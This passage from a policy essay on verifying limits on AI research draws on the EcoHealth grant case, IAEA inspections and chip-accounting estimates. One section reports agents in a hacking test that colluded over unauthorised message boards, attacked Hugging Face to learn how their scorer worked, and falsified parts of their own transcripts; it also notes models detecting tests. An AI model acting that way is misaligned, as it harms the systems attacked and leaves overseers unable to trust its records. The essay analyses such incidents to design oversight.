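In November 2021, NIH requested the Wuhan institute's original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth, whose contract gave it the right to examine them, forwarded the request, but the institute did not provide them. EcoHealth pointed out that in April 2020 NIH had ordered it to stop funding the institute and had terminated the grant five days later. NIH asked for the notebooks 18 months after that, by which time political tension had shut down communication between the two groups of scientists.

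The auditors also found that NIH's stated ground for terminating the grant was invalid and that NIH had not mentioned EcoHealth's right to appeal in its letter. NIH withdrew the termination in July 2020 and suspended the grant instead.

HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024. The missing notebooks were among the reasons, according to *Organization at center of ‘lab leak theory’ suspended from federal funds*, an article by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) lists a forensic summary of the logs of NIH's reporting system among its evidence. In January 2025, after considering EcoHealth's responses, HHS excluded it from federal funding for five years, according to HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025).

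NIH told the auditors that it did not believe the experiments were connected to the virus that causes COVID-19. The official decisions are therefore about EcoHealth's conduct as a grant holder and don't establish where the pandemic came from.

An AI agreement could avoid several of these arguments by being more precise. If the inspectorate approved the March run on condition that the laboratory report any unexpectedly large gain from its new training method, the condition should specify a test and a number, because "unexpectedly large" alone would cause the same trouble as "enhanced growth". For example, the team might have to stop and notify a named official within 48 hours if the new method matched the old one's score on an agreed test with less than half the computing. This would also cover the case of the engineer who notices a surprising result on the ninth day.

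A contract clause may not be enough to secure access to records. EcoHealth had such a clause, but it was useless once the institute stopped cooperating. A laboratory that sends work to a contractor abroad could end up in the same position, innocently or not. It should have to collect the contractor's logs while the work is going on, or at least obtain weekly hashes of the logs, so that any later copy can be checked against the hashes.

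### When nobody at the laboratory intended it

A person has been responsible for every departure so far, even if only through carelessness. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside research organisations published reports on the incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The most useful report for this section is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research.

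OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone on a practice target, using only one specified weakness. The test's creators estimated that about 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be broken into that way, which was a mistake in the test. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to communicate.

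About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. Some may have treated other agents' requests as instructions, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases.

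If OpenAI had filed a plan for this test declaring its purpose, the number of agents and the computing they would use, the log might have matched all three. The departure was in whom the agents communicated with and which outside systems they reached, so a plan for work with agents should declare those too. Checking these against the log might have given an early warning, since OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May.

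METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning, and estimated that they covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the main message board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, at least partly because the software environment had been reset. An inspectorate that treated every gap as a sign of concealment would therefore have been suspicious of most of the transcripts.

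In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had also falsified part of the record of what they did. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to notice, but it could not rule out others that were harder to notice. A tamper-evident log would not solve this problem, because it protects entries only after they are written, and these were already false. Inspectors would need a second record, such as a log of traffic leaving the data centre, from equipment that the agents can't reach.

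The investigation was also much more laborious than checking a clinical trial. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to run AI agents that read the transcripts. The agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and there were too many pages to check all of them by hand.

In this case, the agents left evidence of undeclared communication, an unauthorised attack and falsified records while pursuing their own aim of passing a test. An inspector who found such evidence in a laboratory's log would normally suspect the people who run the laboratory, because people usually falsify records to hide something. Since agents can also produce this evidence, the inspectorate has to consider whether the laboratory has lost control of them, as well as whether the departure was innocent or a breach.

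The distinction affects what should happen next. If the laboratory broke the agreement deliberately, the next step is to decide on a penalty. If it has lost control of its agents, the first task is to stop them, preserve the records and warn anyone they may have attacked. That can't wait for a five-day exchange of letters. The laboratory may also be unable to explain the discrepancy because its staff don't yet know what happened.

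Inspectors would then need more than logs. METR recommends that outside investigators be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution, but it kept METR from testing how the model behaves in similar situations.

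An agreement should give laboratories a reason to report incidents in which they lose control. If it treated every such incident as cheating, a laboratory that discovered one would be tempted to delete the evidence. METR acknowledged that, while drafting its report, it had considered whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. A laboratory that reports promptly could receive a lighter penalty, or none.

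But a laboratory could also use its agents as an excuse. It could give them a vague goal and plenty of chips, hoping they would produce forbidden results, and then claim that it hadn't intended them. The agreement could require the laboratory to delete whatever the agents produced, which would remove much of the benefit, although its engineers would still remember what they had learned. Inspectors could also check when the staff found out about the work and whether they let it continue.

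The unlisted run in the distillation project could be a minor case of this kind. Suppose the laboratory says an agent started the run without any engineer asking for it. Inspectors can read the agent's instructions in the log. If the instructions were to find the best model for customers, with no mention of a limit, the run was probably a misunderstanding, and the laboratory should write better instructions. If the instructions were to train exactly one model, inspectors should ask how the agent was able to start a second, and what else it has started.

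## What a perfect match leaves open

Suppose the laboratory fixes these problems, so that its agents start only the jobs they should, the team files every amendment on time, and all 400 projects match their logs after 12 weeks. Its declarations are then correct, as far as the logs can show. They may still be incomplete, because the inspectors have only compared declared work with logged work.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

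Nuclear inspectors learned this distinction in Iraq. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel-making laboratory at the Al Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and the IAEA inspected them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA had missed for years. Some of the work had taken place in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting.

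Iraq had separated plutonium and run equipment that enriches uranium with magnets in those buildings, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). Inspectors had no routine access to the buildings, and even inside the declared facilities the safeguards agreement limited them to agreed measuring points. Iraq was also building larger plants elsewhere in the country, and some were already operating.

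A correct declaration can reveal little, as Iraq's uranium shows. Iraq properly declared the large amounts of uranium concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse them. But it also produced more than 100 tons of its own and fed this to a secret processing plant. An inspector could have checked the imported concentrate every week and found all of it in place without learning about the plant.

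Iraq did not have to report how much uranium concentrate it produced, because full reporting began at a later, purer stage. It also did not have to declare centrifuge workshops that used no nuclear material, or a plant under construction until 180 days before uranium arrived. An AI agreement could create similar gaps. If laboratories had to declare only projects above 1,000 GPU-hours, a laboratory could leave out hundreds of smaller experiments and its declaration would still be legally complete.

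The IAEA's duty had always covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state declared it. But the agreement's detailed procedures and the IAEA's daily work mostly concerned declared material, and Rosenthal and colleagues blame both. The IAEA could request a special inspection of another site, but people had come to see this as confrontational.

They also suggest that the IAEA may have been relying on governments' intelligence services to tell it about secret sites. In the year before the war, governments were intercepting equipment for Iraq's secret centrifuge programme, but they gave the IAEA no locations, perhaps because they had none. At least one government already suspected a site, Al Tarmiya. The first inspectors to leave for Iraq after the war were told to look for centrifuges there, but the plant used magnets to enrich uranium.

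Rosenthal and colleagues know of no significant diversion of nuclear material under these old agreements. That is some evidence that checking declarations deters cheating with declared material, but a government that wants a bomb can still build a separate, undeclared programme.

Between 1991 and 1997, the IAEA and its member states changed the safeguards system. Inspectors began wiping surfaces for traces of undeclared work, using intelligence from governments, and analysing each country's nuclear programme as a whole instead of one plant at a time. The Additional Protocol then gave them wider declarations and more access. One of the IAEA's stated objectives is now to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in a state that has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material.

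If such a state also carries out the Protocol faithfully, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), the IAEA had drawn this conclusion for 74 countries at the end of 2022. The conclusion means inspectors found no indication of undeclared material or activities, which is weaker than proof that there were none. The IAEA says absolute assurance is impossible.

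The IAEA sometimes declines to draw a conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* mentions 15 states whose old form of agreement, meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, limits what inspectors can check. An AI inspectorate should be equally willing to say that a laboratory's declared projects matched their logs but that it can't judge whether the laboratory had undeclared ones.

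### A plan that reviewers should have refused

A team can declare all of its work and still do forbidden research without the reviewer noticing. Suppose a team wants to test whether a model learns faster when its training data comes in a particular order. The agreement forbids this kind of research, but the team honestly describes the work as data preparation, and the reviewer approves it as routine. The team then does exactly what it declared, so its activity logs match the plan.

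The case for advance plans depends partly on forbidden work leaving log entries that the plan doesn't explain. Here the log contains the whole forbidden experiment, and the plan explains every entry. Scher gives a reason to expect such mistakes. He thinks an agreement might restrict improvements to training data, but that defining which improvements count could be hard.

If 8 of the laboratory's 400 projects are restricted research and reviewers approve a quarter of those by mistake, two restricted projects go ahead with permission. Inspectors would find neither by comparing plans with logs, however carefully they worked.

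To find mistaken approvals, somebody has to compare the work with the agreement itself. Scher's automated code review could do this if it also covered approved projects. It would be better to use a different AI system from the one that reviewed the plans, which might repeat its mistakes. Scher also suggests reviewing results before publication, which could at least keep a forbidden method from spreading after a mistaken approval.

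The inspectorate could also review some finished projects a second time, once their results are known. If it picked 40 of the 400 at random, it would have about a one in five chance of including at least one of the two mistakes. Finding a mistake would help the inspectorate correct its criteria. It shouldn't punish the laboratory for following an approved plan, because that would give other laboratories a reason to describe their work less honestly.

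### A permitted result with a forbidden use

The distillation project can cause trouble even if the reviewers were right to approve it. Suppose this time that there are no discrepancies between its plan and its logs. The team uses 38,000 of its 40,000 GPU-hours, trains one small model on the declared data, evaluates it and deletes the spare copies.

Along the way, the engineers learn which of the large model's answers teach the small model most, and mention this in their evaluation report. The team preparing the next flagship reads the report and realises it could choose its own training data the same way. The permitted project has now advanced restricted research without running any extra jobs, so the plan still explains every job in the log.

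Inspectors have a better chance when somebody uses the finding. If the flagship team chose its data in an unfamiliar way, Scher's review, which checks monitored training for new methods, could reveal it. Inspectors could then look up who had opened the evaluation report and ask the engineers where the idea came from.

They could also test the laboratory's models. If an agreement limits both computing and research, models should not improve much, so a large gain would need an explanation. But Scher warns that researchers are still poor at predicting how changes in development affect a model's abilities, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. He would therefore treat an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate.

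None of this stops an engineer from remembering the finding and using it in a new job two years later. Some of this leakage is unavoidable under an agreement that permits distillation. It may be tolerable if the aim is to slow AI progress, but it is a more serious objection if the aim is to stop that progress.

### Computers outside the log

The laboratory, or a government behind it, could also do forbidden work on computers that it never declared. That work would not appear in any log that inspectors read. Once inspectors found the computers, the breach would be clear.

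A perfect match is no evidence against a hidden project of this kind. If the hidden project shares nothing with the declared projects, the declared projects' logs look the same whether or not it exists, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A government that put the chance of such a project at 5 percent before the check should still put it at 5 percent afterwards.

The amount of computing such a project would need depends on the research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the important ideas behind two leading models needed fewer than eight high-end chips. The estimate comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each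 one, he read the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments and noted the capacity of the hardware.

The table gives four of his examples. The last column is an estimate of how long eight Nvidia H100 chips would take to do the same number of operations at half their peak speed.

| Innovation | Operations in the original experiments | Hardware, in H100s | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
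| Transformer, the design behind most language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | About 0.1 | 3 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of that design | 6 × 10²⁰ | About 3 | 2 days |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 1.6 × 10²³ | Not listed | 15 months |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips | Negligible | About 50 | Too few chips for the original test |

Barnett's "half" is less certain for chips than for operations. His appendix lists the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 13 of those used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. That is more than half of 23 but only about a third of 36. The operation counts cover all 36 innovations, and exactly half used fewer than 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could do in about three days.

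The study also counts only published experiments that worked. Researchers may have tried many other ideas first, and later papers may have reported the large-scale tests. Barnett leaves out all work after pretraining and companies that keep their methods secret. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully than those in his sample did.

His figures may also go out of date. The amount of hardware used to develop innovations was growing by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, and a hidden project of that size would be much easier to find. But researchers may have used more chips simply because they had more, so the trend doesn't show that they needed them.

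Even with these doubts, a small hidden cluster could do useful research. Eight chips running for a year provide about 70,000 GPU-hours, less than twice what the distillation project declared. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

### From a small experiment to a powerful model

A hidden cluster is much less useful for building a frontier model. Promising ideas still need testing at large scale. Even DeepSeek-V3, known for its low training cost, took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Eight chips of the same kind would have needed about 40 years.

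A violator would therefore want to use a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring under most plausible agreements. This is why Scher gives high priority to reviewing the methods used in monitored training. A secret group could discover a better method on its own chips, but it would risk exposure when it tried to use that method to train a large model.

This protection would weaken as methods improved. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares DeepSeek-V3 with a Llama model that took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's reported chip time, but if it is roughly right, DeepSeek-V3 needed less than a tenth as much. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, eight chips could train a model that matches DeepSeek-V3 in about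 18 months.

That is probably too pessimistic, because the rate reflects a whole industry's work, with many ideas shared across it. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. A small secret group would probably improve its methods much more slowly.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an AI Frontiers commentary from August 2026, is more optimistic about finding hidden projects. It notes that only a few companies make advanced chips, so governments could compare those companies' production and sales records with the computing that laboratories declare, then check satellite images and electricity use.

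Accounting for a country's chips would probably reveal a secret data centre with 50,000 of them, but it would work less well against a cluster of eight. If a country had a million chips and inspectors could account for 99.9 percent of them, the missing thousand would be enough for 125 such clusters. Most of the missing chips might only be broken or left out of an inventory.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions. A state could use one to run experiments and to run AI models that generate research ideas and write the code to test them. For now, most AI research needs both experts and chips. If AI systems became good enough at research before an agreement took effect, a secret project would need only chips.

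### People who know about the project

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. For declared laboratories, he favours automated monitoring of what their AI models are working on, together with code review. Both views are informal judgements.

Whistleblowers are useful here because they don't depend on the log. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden project and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

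1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a year passes without a whistleblower's report, a government that started with a 5 percent suspicion can lower it to about 2 percent. If only five people know about the project, the chance of a report is about 10 percent, so a year without one barely lowers the suspicion. Replacing researchers with AI systems would also leave fewer potential whistleblowers. A secret project would also choose loyal people, who are less likely to report it, so 2 percent may be too low.

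Governments can try to raise that figure. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as an example to follow. It pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Intelligence agencies can look for other signs, such as payments for rented chips or the hiring of researchers.

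A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that, before the war, the IAEA could have acted on the suspicions about Al Tarmiya without much stronger evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state have inspectors visit any facility in another member state at short notice, and Scher suggests a similar rule for AI. But no member has ever used that right, so the precedent shows only that governments will agree to such a rule.

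AI Frontiers proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside both countries' leading laboratories, with access to staff, messages, work records and code. The inspectors might overhear that the distillation team's finding had reached the flagship team, or notice that a good researcher was doing little declared work. Laboratories would have to reveal many of their secrets, although the article argues that determined governments can steal these anyway. Inspectors would still miss a group that had never declared itself.

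### What a false declaration is good for

A declaration can help expose a hidden project even though the people running the project won't mention it, because they have to make a definite false statement that someone may be able to contradict.

In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single operation. Samples that inspectors took at the plant showed that there had been several operations. American satellite images also showed two undeclared structures nearby that looked like stores for radioactive waste. If North Korea had said nothing about its past work, the samples would still have been interesting, but they wouldn't have shown that it had given a false account.

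The IAEA asked to inspect the two structures, and North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council, which could not make it comply. Rosenthal and colleagues think the discovery was probably easier because the suspicious sites were at or beside declared ones. A hidden AI project may likewise be easier to find if it shares staff or equipment with a declared laboratory.

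South Africa cooperated much more. Its first declaration, in 1991, listed nuclear material but not its past weapons programme. It arguably had no duty to disclose the programme if the weapons and any undeclared material were gone. Inspectors investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle repairs, and an abandoned nuclear facility just outside the fence of a declared site. They also found discrepancies in the inventory. Their questions helped persuade South Africa to disclose in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then interview former managers and workers.

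An AI agreement could require each laboratory to declare that it has listed all its projects and computers, including contractors' work and rented chips. Scher suggests having at least five employees from different parts of the organisation regularly state that no restricted research is under way or planned. He thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator, who could choose employees who would lie or who didn't know about the research.

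The statements would still give inspectors something specific to ask about in interviews. Suppose a former engineer reports that the laboratory had rented chips abroad for experiments on its next flagship model. Inspectors could ask each signer what they knew about the rental and compare the answers with payment records. The laboratory would have to explain why it left the rental off a list of computers it had signed as complete, whereas without such a list it could claim it had thought the agreement didn't cover the rental.
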